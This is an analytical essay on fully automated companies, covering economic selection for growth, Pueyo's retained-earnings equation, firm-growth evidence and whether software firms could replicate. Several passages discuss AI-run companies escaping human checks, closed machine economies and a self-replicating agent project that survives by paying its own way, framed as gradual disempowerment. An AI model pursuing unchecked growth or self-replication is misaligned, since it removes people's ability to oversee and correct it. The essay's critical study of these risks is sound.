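# Fully automated companies and the growth-and-replication objective

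## What a company without human labour is, and the argument about its goals

A fully automated company is one in which software does all the managing and machines or software do all the production. It employs nobody, although people may still own it. So far it is mostly an idea, which lawyers, economists and bloggers have discussed since at least the 1980s. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent parliament a bill that would recognise an "automated company". The bill defines this as a company that needs neither employees nor other human resources for its ordinary operation, according to Florencia Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* (2026).

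A company without human labour would still need goals. Goal-setting means deciding what a company is for and how to trade its aims off against each other, not how to achieve them. People do this today, but according to one argument, a fixed instruction for the company to grow and found more companies like itself could set the goals instead. This instruction is the growth-and-replication objective. To judge whether it could replace people, it helps to know which human decisions automation removes and which it leaves in place.

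### Four layers of a battery company

People make decisions at four layers of a company, and machines could take over each layer separately. Production is the work of designing and making the product. Management directs that work and sets prices. Investment is the choice of which companies get capital. Ownership is the legal claim to a company's profits and final authority over its future.

Scott Alexander's 2016 blog post *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, considers the motives of the people connected to an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes that technology improves human life, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A parent buys one of the cars to drive a child to sports practice. The company makes a profit, but hardly anybody involved cares about profit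 for its own sake.

The company automates production first. A genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the ones that score best, replaces the inventor, and robots replace the workers. No inventor is left to pursue a battery chemistry out of curiosity, and no worker to refuse to ship a batch that looks wrong. The chief executive still decides what to sell and how much fire risk to accept for a lighter battery.

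Then software replaces the chief executive too, and the battery company is fully automated. People still have a small but important role. Shareholders and the directors they elect choose the software's goals, and they can switch to other software if they dislike the results.

At the investment layer, a venture capital fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, so people no longer judge whether batteries deserve the money more than hospitals. People still own the fund and can set its target return or exclude certain industries.

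Ownership differs from the other layers. Alexander doubted that humans would disappear from it by default. Humans have to finance the first company, so he reasoned that the chain of owners should end in humans, however long it grows, though he asked whether this was right. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined a company with no human owners. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells his 1986 story of the Personless Corporation, a maker of small widgets that goes public, later buys back all its own shares, dismisses every employee and hands management to computers. After that, nobody collects the profits, elects the directors or decides to close the business. The people who still matter to it, such as customers, lenders and legislators, are all outside the company.

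The blogger James Stanley points out that a company without owners does not need a surplus and could charge its customers exactly what it spends. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues instead that a company with no dividends to pay can reinvest everything and outgrow its rivals. Since a company without owners could do either, removing the owners does not by itself give it the aim of growing. Somebody has to write that aim in, or competition has to eliminate the companies that lack it.

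The layers would probably not lose their people all at once. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies look for efficiency one department at a time rather than planning full automation. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks, with human boards doing something like management. Automated management spreads over the next few years, and cheap general-purpose robots take most of the remaining physical jobs late in the decade. Human directors last longest, because nearly every country in the story still requires them by law in 2041. By then many of them let AI systems do much of the job, so a layer can remain formally human well after people have stopped making any of its decisions.

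Writers who recommend automation tend to stop short of automating a company's top-level decisions. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) sorts business models by degree of automation and leaves strategic oversight and governance to people even at the most autonomous stage. The software company Replit similarly writes, "People still choose the destination," in an essay about self-driving companies quoted in *The autonomous company*, a vendor's blog post.

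Argentina's bill goes further by making human shareholders optional. But, as The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out, its most autonomous type of company needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. In August the governing bloc's Senate leader announced amendments to require responsible humans in automated companies, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*, and the text may change again.

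### Who sets a company's objective today

In law, a company is an artificial person. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, explains in an introduction to the subject that a company exists separately from its shareholders. It can sign contracts in its own name, but it has no wishes of its own, so its objective has to come from people.

A company's objective is what its decisions are supposed to serve, including the rule for which aim takes priority when two conflict. Founders write a first version into the charter, often so broadly that it excludes very little. Directors turn it into a strategy and appoint managers to execute it. Shareholders can vote the directors out. People have long disputed how far directors must put shareholders' returns first. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers should do what the owners want, which is generally, but not necessarily,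 to make money. An owner may, for example, want a battery factory to stay in the town where it started, even if that lowers profit.

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as managers do for shareholders. (An "AI agent" is a program that carries out tasks on its own, though it can also be an agent in the economic sense.) The principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principal and has different aims. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that if copies of one AI system filled every post in a company, there would be no conflict between staff and management. The conflict between the company's software and its shareholders would get worse, however, because the software would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing.

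*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that owners delegate despite that problem because managers can adapt to unforeseen events, while rigid instructions cannot. Delegation loses some of its value once the parameters of a decision are computable, because owners can then put detailed instructions into a charter or contract. The growth-and-replication objective would go further by fixing the aim itself in the charter and leaving nobody to reinterpret it.

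Computability helps most with decisions whose aim is already settled. Software may well be able to work out which of two battery designs will earn more over ten years. But it can determine how much profit to give up for fewer fires only if somebody settled that trade-off when choosing what the software should maximise.

### The argument in five steps

The case for leaving people out of goal-setting altogether can be put like this:

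1. Competition favours growth. Some companies keep and reinvest more of their earnings than others (these are their retained earnings), and they expand faster. Over time they make up more and more of the economy. This change in the population of companies is economic selection.
2. Companies made of software can copy themselves. A successful human company is hard to reproduce because it consists of particular people, whereas a program and its data can run in a second place tomorrow.
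3. An economy of such companies needs no outside buyers. The battery maker sells to trucking companies, which carry ore for mining companies, which supply the battery maker. If the circle is complete, it is a closed machine economy, with no human consumption anywhere in it.
4. "Grow and replicate" is complete enough to direct a company. Whatever choice comes up, the instruction picks out an answer, or at least enough of one for the software to act on.
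5. The arrangement remains acceptable without human check, that is, without any point at which a person can notice, refuse or correct what a company does.

People who discuss this material easily confuse two conclusions drawn from it. The prediction claim is that competition will leave mainly companies that act as if they pursued growth, whatever anyone intended. The design claim is that people could deliberately make growth and replication a company's fixed objective and stop setting its goals.

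The prediction depends mostly on the first step. Copying would speed the process up, and a closed machine economy would remove the limit that human demand places on it. The prediction doesn't require anyone to write down an instruction to grow. A company whose charter tells it to make good batteries supports the prediction if it has survived because it behaved as though its goal were growth. A lasting population of companies that pay out their earnings, stay the same size and remain in business would count against it.

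The design claim depends on steps four and five. It could hold even where competition is weak, since a monopolist could also adopt the objective. Anyone who proposes to stop setting goals has to explain why the results will be tolerable, and for whom, whereas someone who only makes the prediction does not.

The proposal does not follow from the forecast. If selection is going to install this objective anyway, that shows only that the outcome is hard to avoid, not that it is good or that people lose nothing by choosing it now. Most writers who find the forecast plausible think the outcome would be terrible.

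Step three poses another difficulty for the design claim. One ordinary human check on a company is that customers can take their money elsewhere. That check weakens to the extent that completely automated companies could survive on each other's orders, and more then depends on step five.

### Who has argued for which part

Nobody well known seems to have defended all five steps together. The full argument is a reconstruction from pieces that different people made for different purposes, and some of them would object to this use of their work.

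Dan-Cohen imagined a Personless Corporation that keeps its contract and property rights after the last person has gone, and used it to question how far a corporation resembles a person. His purpose was legal, and the story has little to do with growth. Vivek Haldar later made the link to size in a blog post, *The Automatic Corporation*, which Eugene Wei quoted in 2014 in *The automatic corporation?*. Haldar described business logic moving gradually into software until people only supply the parameters. He also cited a rule of thumb that a company's productivity measures rise with the number of employees to the power of four fifths, so doubling the staff raises output by only about 74 per cent. He hypothesised that the loss comes from the limited amount of information that individual humans can process. If he was right, replacing human managers with software would remove one constraint on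 company size.

Lawyers also asked what form such a business could take. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri, Grant and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical cloud-storage service that runs purely on algorithmic rules, takes payments online and spends them on its own upkeep. The company has no people and, again, no particular goal of expanding.

Alexander supplied the third step, as a warning. He described an automated economy that mines, builds and perhaps colonises other planets, and called it "utterly pointless". He said the essay was "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land, though he was not sure he had understood him. He also doubted much of the scenario. He thought closed loops would form only by accident, because the first companies have to sell to humans, and he expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to arrive before anyone could build an economy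 around it.

Pueyo gives the clearest statement of the prediction claim. His paper is a thought experiment about superintelligence in a nearly unregulated market, and it assumes that the technical problem of giving machines the goals their makers intend has been solved. Growth emerges as the goal through selection among companies, not because programmers choose it. He works out this selection from an equation for the companies' aggregate retained earnings. With human incomes at a minimum, demand shrinks to the companies' own investment, and Pueyo remarks that this "would serve no purpose". His remedy is degrowth, a deliberate move away from economic expansion, which puts him very far from the design claim.

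Patel is the main source for the second step, and his tone is more excited than alarmed. He expects automated companies to grow and evolve at unprecedented speed because, unlike human ones, they can copy whatever works. He gives the essay only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. In his account, the market still controls these companies, because their internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. His scenario therefore falls well short of a company left alone with an instruction to grow.

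The recent warnings mostly describe the same outcome as Alexander and Pueyo, with more institutional detail. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, automated companies come to trade with each other because automated suppliers answer in seconds, while human ones take hours. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paper clips, replacing the clips with shareholder value. He thinks governments can prevent this through labour, antitrust and company law.

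The closest example of the design claim is Automaton, an open-source software project. Its creator, under the name Sigil, describes a self-improving, self-replicating AI agent that needs no human operator and has to pay for its own computing: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis, treats the project as a step towards gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI systems. Automaton still falls short of the full claim, because an agent could cover its costs and survive without growing. Its makers also made replication subject to three unchangeable rules, on avoiding harm, creating value and being transparent, according to AI Explorer's *Automaton*, a short write-up on a developers' site.

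Argentine advocates of companies without people have not gone as far as step five either. The bill draws on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who heads the satellite company Satellogic. Pessarini reports that Kargieman's own proposal included supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch for the company. In a letter summarised in Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026), Argentine civil society groups recall that he told a Senate committee that such companies need more regulation than traditional ones.

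## Why competition may favour companies that grow

Long before anyone could seriously plan to automate a company, economists worked out how competition could give companies a goal that nobody chose. They had businesses run by people in mind, and most wanted to know why simple theories of business predict as well as they do. Few set out to show that competition favours companies that grow, and some of their arguments support that conclusion less than they seem to.

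### Survival without intention

In textbooks, a company picks the most profitable action. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that real managers cannot follow this rule because they don't know what an action will bring. Each option has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. One battery design might earn more on average than another but carry a larger risk of a ruinous recall. Alchian thought that when a manager is choosing between two such options, it makes no sense to ask which one "maximises profit".

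He suggested looking at results instead. Companies survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the drivers knew. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, the remaining traffic will be there instead, without any driver having changed course.

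The prediction claim relies on the same kind of reasoning, but Alchian's test for survival is fairly mild. A company needs only to make some profit, not the maximum, and to do better than its actual rivals. A battery maker that earns a modest profit, pays it all out and stays the same size for a century passes easily.

Companies can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a company's long life is weak evidence that it had the right goal, unless we also know how many companies started with that goal.

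Competition can only select among the types of company that people try, so it cannot favour a company that keeps all its earnings if nobody founds one. Alchian distinguished the chance that a type of company appears from the chance that it survives once it exists.

Milton Friedman made a related argument in a 1953 essay on economic method. He noted that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, although leaves do not try to do anything. Similarly, he thought economists may assume that companies maximise profit, because a company that behaved very differently would probably not last. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, find the same "as if" reasoning in Alchian. On their reading, real companies cannot be rational profit maximisers, but markets "adopt" the ones that fit, so economists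 can model the survivors as if they maximised profit rationally.

The economist Sidney Winter thought Friedman's argument left out an important part of the mechanism. If a company succeeds by accident, other companies may not be able to learn what it did right. He also expected selection to have little force where competition is weak. Even if Friedman's argument works, it only shows that companies will act as if they wanted profit. They could still hand that profit to their shareholders every year rather than use it to grow.

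### From surviving to growing

Winter and Richard Nelson linked profit to growth in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. As Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) summarise it in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, profitable companies grow and unprofitable ones shrink. A company reinvests its profits, which strengthens its position and brings more profit to reinvest.

Evolutionary economists often describe the result with an equation called replicator dynamics, which biologists also use. In words:

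change in a company's market share = its share × (its fitness − average fitness)

"Fitness" stands for whatever makes a company competitive, such as efficiency or profitability. A company gains market share if its fitness is above average and loses share if it is below, even if it is doing well in absolute terms. Stanley Metcalfe built much of his work on this distance from the average. Pueyo cites him, among other economists, for the view that companies tend to maximise their growth because of something like natural selection.

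How much a company reinvests could strongly affect how fast it grows. For example, two companies start with the same capital, and each earns 12 per cent a year on whatever capital it has. One reinvests everything and grows by 12 per cent a year. The other pays half its earnings to its shareholders and grows by 6 per cent.

| Years | Capital of the company that reinvests everything (start = 1) | Capital of the company that pays out half (start = 1) | Reinvesting company's share of their combined capital |
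|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 63% |
| 20 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 75% |
| 30 | 30.0 | 5.7 | 84% |
| 60 | 898 | 33 | 96% |

The two companies are equally good at making things. After 30 years, the dividend-paying company is nearly six times its original size and has paid its shareholders 4.7 times its starting capital. Both companies are successes by Alchian's standard. The claim that competition favours growth means that faster-growing companies will make up most of the economy, even if the others survive.

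The example assumes that the return stays at 12 per cent however big a company gets, which is optimistic. A company with 30 times its original capital has probably used up its best opportunities. Still, the reinvesting company would grow faster than its rival as long as its return stayed above 6 per cent.

The effect of dividends also depends on how shareholders use them. Money spent on holidays stops compounding, but if shareholders put every cent into new companies that also earn 12 per cent, total capital grows as fast as if the original company had kept the money. Selection of this kind therefore works against consumption, and against payouts only to the extent that people consume them.

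### Managers who want growth anyway

Other economists thought that large companies pursue growth simply because their managers like it. William Baumol proposed in 1959 that big companies try to maximise their sales, as long as profits stay high enough to keep shareholders content. He noted that managers' pay and standing tend to follow the size of the business more closely than its profit.

In Robin Marris's 1964 theory of company growth, managers want a larger company because it brings them more money, power and status, but they also want to keep their jobs. Fast growth uses up earnings that could have gone to shareholders and leads the company into less promising products. If the company grows too fast, its share price falls so low compared with its assets that an outsider can buy it cheaply and dismiss the managers. The threat of takeover therefore limits how fast managers can expand the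 company.

Full automation would change both halves of this theory. Software has no salary or social standing to improve, so the personal motive for growth would disappear along with the managers. The takeover limit could disappear too, because takeovers require shares that someone can buy. Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation, for example, owns all of its own shares, so nobody could take it over.

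Pueyo doubts that managers' wishes ever fully explained why companies pursue growth. He thinks that the management of a large corporation has motives of its own as a group, that opaque algorithms are becoming part of this group, and that companies partly shape what people want. If selection makes companies pursue growth, it can continue to do so when they no longer have human managers.

### Pueyo's equation, term by term

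Pueyo starts from the premise that companies depend heavily on retained earnings to grow. If so, selection should favour whatever increases retained earnings, and he writes them out for all companies in an economy together:

RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − g

RE is the amount that companies keep in a year. F is the value of what they produce from natural resources (R), labour (L) and capital (K), which includes intelligent machines. F also depends on the state of the environment, because the same inputs may yield less on a hotter or dirtier planet. To get RE, Pueyo subtracts from F wages (w for each unit of labour), the dividends and interest that households receive (i for each unit of capital), the wear on capital (δ, or depreciation), and net taxes (g). Payments between companies cancel out, so a dividend from a battery maker to a mining company does not change RE.

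The same calculation works for one company if we deduct what it pays its suppliers. Suppose it has capital of 100 and produces 60 a year. It spends 30 on wages, loses 10 to depreciation and owes 8 in tax, which leaves 12, the 12 per cent return from the earlier example. If it pays households 6 in dividends, it grows by 6 per cent; if it pays them nothing, it grows by 12 per cent. If it then replaces half its staff with software that costs almost nothing, and its taxes stay the same, it has 27 left instead of 12. With these invented numbers, halving the wage bill raises growth more than abolishing dividends does.

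An individual company usually has little control over wages, because staff leave if it pays less than its rivals. It has more control over how many people it employs. Alchian described how selection might affect this even if nobody planned it. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Companies that happen to use less labour per machine now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the average company ends up with fewer workers per machine.

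Pueyo thinks L could plausibly fall to zero, but he doesn't assume it will. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need minerals that are becoming scarcer. People might therefore remain the cheaper option for work that doesn't require great strength or intelligence. In that case, he expects wages to fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work. He also expects companies to get better at making people want to work and consume, through targeted advertising and machines that appeal to human emotions.

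A company has less choice over its taxes, though it can move or lobby. In Pueyo's scenario, governments exist mainly to serve markets, and g becomes a sum they negotiate with companies. The state continues surveillance and coercion and increasingly automates its own decisions.

Companies would also gain from getting more output out of the same resources, and from using machines that last longer, except where competition forces them to replace equipment quickly. Pueyo doesn't expect this to benefit nature much, because a company that aims to grow will use what it saves to produce more. Economists call this the rebound effect.

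Wages, dividends and taxes are the main ways a company's income reaches people. The thought experiment is disturbing because all three are costs in the equation, just as worn-out machinery is.

However, the equation's result for one company may not hold for the whole economy. Wages also pay for much of what companies sell, and the equation includes this demand only implicitly, in F. One company can gain by cutting its wage bill, but if all companies do so at once, they lose sales unless they buy enough from each other to make up the difference. Pueyo acknowledges that it is unclear whether the economy would grow fastest if each company grew as fast as it could.

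### The conditions he needs

In real economies, minimum wages, corporate taxes, environmental law and the available technology limit how far companies can push these terms. Pueyo removes almost all of these limits by assuming a nearly unregulated market and technology close to the best that is physically possible. Wages, payouts and taxes near zero are therefore an extreme case, and the paper doesn't estimate how close an ordinary economy would come to it.

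Governments can change which companies thrive by changing the rules, and this is roughly what Pueyo recommends. He wants companies to attract more demand if they pay more in wages, and less if they use more natural resources. One of his examples is a "common good balance sheet", which scores a company's social and environmental record so that customers and public bodies can take it into account.

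He is much more sceptical of leaving the competition as it is and adding a few rules to give people a share of the proceeds. He argues that globalisation has made it harder for governments to take power back from markets, and that nobody knows how to write regulations for such a variety of software. These worries are reasonable, but they show only that politics could fail to restrain selection.

Few of the economists closest to Pueyo's work followed up his warning. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) describe it as one of only two earlier studies to connect AI with "post-growth" research, which questions the pursuit of GDP growth in rich countries. They argue that developing advanced AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth would amount to training it to pursue that goal. They would prefer an economy that aims for enough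 rather than as much as possible, with caps on resource use. Their paper extends Pueyo's concern to inequality and safety, but it doesn't test whether selection among companies is strong enough to have the effect he describes.

### Who would fund a company that never pays out?

Pushing i to zero creates a problem, because people buy shares in the hope of getting money back. A company that announced it would never pay anyone anything should struggle to raise capital, and without capital it can't outgrow its competitors.

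Pueyo replies that people have other reasons to invest besides future consumption, and that companies could strengthen these, for example by getting investors to identify with them. He admits that consumer advertising has the opposite effect, since it makes people want to spend. More importantly, he thinks companies owned by other companies would have the same advantage as companies without effective owners, such as nonprofits, because neither has to pay households. He also does not think the economy will need human investors to decide where capital should go. He notes that automated systems already accounted for between half and two thirds of share trading in the United States in the years before he wrote.

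Pueyo also compares human owners to parasites, which draw resources from organisms that surpass them in information and control. Individual parasites often die, but their species persist because they reproduce in huge numbers. Owners can't do that, so he expects their income to be unstable in a competitive economy. The analogy overlooks shareholders' legal rights against the company, which courts can enforce, and their power to vote to replace its directors.

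The experience of human investors partly supports him. Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company that Warren Buffett ran for six decades, paid only one dividend under him, in 1967. Shareholders didn't mind, because the shares became more valuable and they could sell them. But Berkshire was only deferring the payout. People who bought the shares were paying for a claim on its growing assets, and Berkshire later returned money by buying back some of its shares. For i to fall to zero permanently, that claim would have to disappear or become useless.

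Pueyo's reply works better for later generations of companies than for the first. Once a company earns enough to finance its own expansion, it doesn't need new money from households, and it can found subsidiaries that never had a human shareholder. But the original investors still ultimately own the whole group, and they can demand a payout unless the company buys them out or they lose their legal protection. Competition alone doesn't remove them, but it favours owners who leave their money in the company over owners who spend it. Even an economy that people still own could therefore gradually shift towards companies that pay out very little.

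### Do more profitable companies actually grow faster?

Nobody has data on a population of companies without people, but economists have tested the general idea on ordinary companies. If Nelson and Winter's cycle of profit and reinvestment has a strong effect, companies with higher profits should expand more.

*Testing the principle of 'growth of the fitter'* (Coad, 2007) looked for this pattern in French manufacturing. The working-paper version tracked 9,721 companies from 1996 to 2002, using a statistical method designed to separate the effect of profit on growth from the reverse effect and to allow for lasting differences between companies. Past profits had a positive effect on the growth of sales and employment, but a negative effect on the growth of value added, which is roughly sales minus bought-in goods and services. Growth had a strong positive effect on profitability. Dosi and colleagues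 describe Coad's effect of profit on growth as positive but small.

In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues used larger panels of French and Italian manufacturers with at least 20 employees, covering about 1990 to 2004. They compared companies within narrow industries, such as machine tools, so that most would be real competitors. They measured growth by sales, profitability by operating margin (profit before depreciation, interest and tax, as a share of sales), and productivity by value added per employee.

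More productive companies were clearly more profitable, but a plot of growth against profitability was nearly flat. A more careful analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found a positive but very weak link in nearly every industry. Profitability typically accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in growth rates, while unidentified characteristics of individual companies explained much more.

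Another result from the same study may weaken the payout example even more. Profitability was very persistent, so a company with high margins one year usually had them the next, but growth was not. On a scale where 0 means that this year's figure doesn't help predict next year's and 1 means that differences between companies carry over in full, profitability scored 0.94 in Italy and 0.97 in France, while growth scored only 0.19 and 0.17. The table above assumes that one company outgrows another for 30 years in a row. Real companies mostly seem to grow unevenly, and a company that outgrows its rival only in some years takes far longer to become dominant.

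Both countries' samples leave out very small companies. The French sample also excludes companies that went through mergers or similar restructuring, which is a significant gap because buying competitors is one way for a rich company to grow.

Young companies might show stronger selection, because many of them fail. Dosi and colleagues followed a representative group of American businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years. More productive companies were more likely to survive, though the effect was modest. Relative profitability had no significant effect on survival and played a negligible role in growth. Improvements in productivity mattered more for growth than the level of productivity, which doesn't fit the simple replicator equation very well. The earlier studies of young companies they reviewed also had mixed results. Past profits helped sales growth in knowledge-intensive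 Swedish companies, made no significant difference in Spanish manufacturing and were associated with slower growth among young listed companies in South Korea.

In at least some samples, productivity predicts growth somewhat better than profit does. According to the same review, it explained about 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in growth among manufacturers in China, and a similar share in a comparison of France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Even so, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2013), who made the four-country comparison in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, concluded that selection was weak in all four countries, although it had more effect on small and medium-sized companies.

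Events also seem to happen in a different order from Nelson and Winter's cycle. *Exploring the processes of firm growth* (Coad, 2010) found that French manufacturers tended to add staff first, then sales, then profits. Growth in profits was not followed by much growth in employment or sales. *Inter-relationship between firm growth and profitability in a context of economic crisis* (Fuertes-Callén and Cuellar-Fernández, 2019) likewise found that growth raised profits in the short term among Spanish manufacturers between 2000 and 2014. If growth makes companies more profitable, competition could reward expansion even where profits do little to finance it.

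These findings are evidence against the idea that competition is already sorting companies efficiently by profit. They test Pueyo's version less directly because they are based on profit before anyone decides what to do with it. A very profitable family business that distributes all its profit and never expands weakens the measured link between profit and growth, even though it behaves as the payout example predicts. A better test would be to follow companies that earn similar returns but retain different shares of them.

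Automation could make selection stronger. Bottazzi and colleagues raise the possibility that companies with plenty of money are unable or unwilling to use it to expand. The owner of a machine-tool firm, for example, may prefer to stay at 50 employees and keep weekends free. Running the firm with software that has a standing instruction to reinvest would remove that reluctance, and the software might follow the same policy for decades. But the firm could still run out of customers for machine tools, and it would then need another business that earned as much.

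## Whether automated companies can copy themselves

A machine-tool firm that runs out of customers at home might found a second firm abroad. If the new firm works as well as the old one, success is no longer limited to one market. Selection through retained earnings doesn't require copying, because a company can come to dominate an economy by getting bigger. But copying could also let later companies inherit what worked in earlier ones and improve on it, which human companies are surprisingly bad at.

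### Why human companies scarcely evolve

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why today's businesses don't all descend from one superbly efficient company of fifty years ago. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary a great deal in efficiency, and competition eliminates some of them, but Branwen argues that they cannot replicate. A bacterium divides into two nearly indistinguishable cells, but a new company set up by a large corporation may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful, because those belonged to particular people working together. Buying a company doesn't copy the buyer either, since the acquired company keeps its own character. Many companies even change as they age, struggling to preserve their culture or replace their founder.

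Branwen adds that an average corporation seems little more efficient than one of fifty years ago, apart from the gains from new technology. This is an impression rather than a measurement. Franchises are a partial exception. McDonald's can copy its restaurants closely because each franchisee gets a manual, standard equipment and approved suppliers, but it doesn't copy the head office that worked out how to run them.

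In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how much selection companies undergo. He accepts that they compete for limited resources, sometimes have offspring and sometimes die. However, he says that much of a company's personality comes from its top executives, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build up over only about four generations. By contrast, DNA is copied with roughly one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can stay intact for the 768 generations it needs to spread, and another gene can then build on it.

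Bankruptcy still filters out the less competent companies. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be in tonight's sky, but long-lived stars don't pass on their longevity, so selection doesn't make later stars last longer. He thinks the complicated features of companies come mainly from human intelligence, and that selection adds little afterwards.

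Companies can also imitate each other without reproducing. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that rivals will probably copy any successful idea. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even after decades of promotion.

### How faithful the copying has to be

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying:

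Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is how much of some trait a company has, such as a good system for buying materials. The average over all companies is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is the number of successors a company leaves, and w̄ is the average number. A company that stays in business can count as one of its own successors.
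- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if companies with more of the trait tend to leave more successors.
- Δz is the average trait of a company's successors minus the company's own trait. It is negative if copying loses some of the trait.
- E means the average over all the original companies, so E(wΔz) gives more weight to copying losses in companies with many successors.

Yudkowsky uses the simple version, which has only the covariance term, and mentions that some cases need a correction term. For companies, the correction may well be larger than the covariance term.

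Suppose half of all companies have a useful trait (z = 1) and leave two successors each, while the other half lack it (z = 0) and leave one. The average company leaves 1.5 successors, and the covariance is 0.25, so selection adds 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, to the average trait. The result then depends on copying fidelity:

| Share of the trait that successors keep | Effect of selection | Effect of copying | Average trait, before → after |
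|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.17 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| 75% | +0.17 | −0.17 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| 40% | +0.17 | −0.40 | 0.50 → 0.27 |

At 40 per cent fidelity, the trait becomes rarer even though the better companies leave twice as many successors. Fidelity would have to be 75 per cent for the trait to stay equally common, and higher if the advantage were smaller. If the better companies left only 1.1 successors each, copies would have to keep about 95 per cent of the trait.

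Copying can also be too exact for evolution. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying nanodevices so that changing a single bit would scramble everything. Identical devices have no differences for selection to act on, and a thousand identical battery companies could spread across a continent without evolving. This supports the design claim a little, because people could in principle lock the same objective into every descendant of a company. But another reader of the post pointed out that a single error could cause trouble without a long process of evolution. If one device loses the circuit that stops it replicating, its descendants can multiply without limit. The same kind of trouble could follow if a copy of a company lost a limit on expansion.

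### What changes when the staff are software

Dwarkesh Patel argues that Branwen's puzzle would not apply to automated companies. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. A company could then train one outstanding engineer and run a million copies, each with the same skills and judgment. Because all the copies share the cost of training, the company could afford to give them far more expertise than any person has time to acquire.

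An automated company could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Management might change even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot supervise 200,000 employees himself, but Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Pichai replacing all 30,000 middle managers and handling every negotiation.

The copies could then merge what they learn. A central AI would send out specialised versions of itself and learn from their experience, through written summaries or direct changes to the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the copy running a battery plant in Poland found a way to waste less lithium, the copy running a plant in Mexico could use it the next day. Human organisations have to teach people new methods, which can take years.

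Patel's last step is the descendant company. Even if Elon Musk is exceptionally good at building hardware companies, nobody can make a hundred copies of him and give each one $100 million and a different industry. If an AI had the same talent, investors could do that, and the most successful version could become the template for the next company.

In Price's equation, better copying brings the second term closer to zero, which is what cumulative selection needs. Merging, however, could weaken selection. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that in textbook cases of evolution, traits pass only from parents to offspring, whereas companies also borrow ideas from their rivals. The more they borrow, the weaker natural selection becomes. If a group of automated companies shared every improvement immediately, its members would differ too little for selection to have much effect.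 The group could improve very quickly, but mostly through learning rather than selection.

Selection between rival groups could still be strong because they would not share everything. Patel expects data and other intellectual property to become a company's main protection once talent is easy to copy. General Motors might clone an engineer as good as Tesla's, but it couldn't get the driving data behind Tesla's software without stealing it.

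### The parts that don't copy

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out what a machine would need to reproduce itself. His machine has a blueprint, a copier that duplicates the blueprint, a constructor that builds what the blueprint describes, and a controller that runs the other parts in order. The offspring also gets a blueprint, so it can repeat the process. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that copying a computer file doesn't count as self-reproduction, because the operating system does the copying.

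An automated company's blueprint is its software and data, which are cheap to copy. The constructor is harder to copy. An online business can rent servers, but a battery company needs a site, a power connection, machinery and something to put up the building. It could copy its management software in an afternoon but still have to wait two years for a factory.

Some of the knowledge in the blueprint may also be wrong for the new place. The software may include records of which local supplier delivers on time and machine settings for the local humidity, which are not much use in another country. If only 40 per cent of a company's advantage comes from things it can take along, and the rest from a good site and a cheap electricity contract, the company is in the bottom row of the table even with flawless software.

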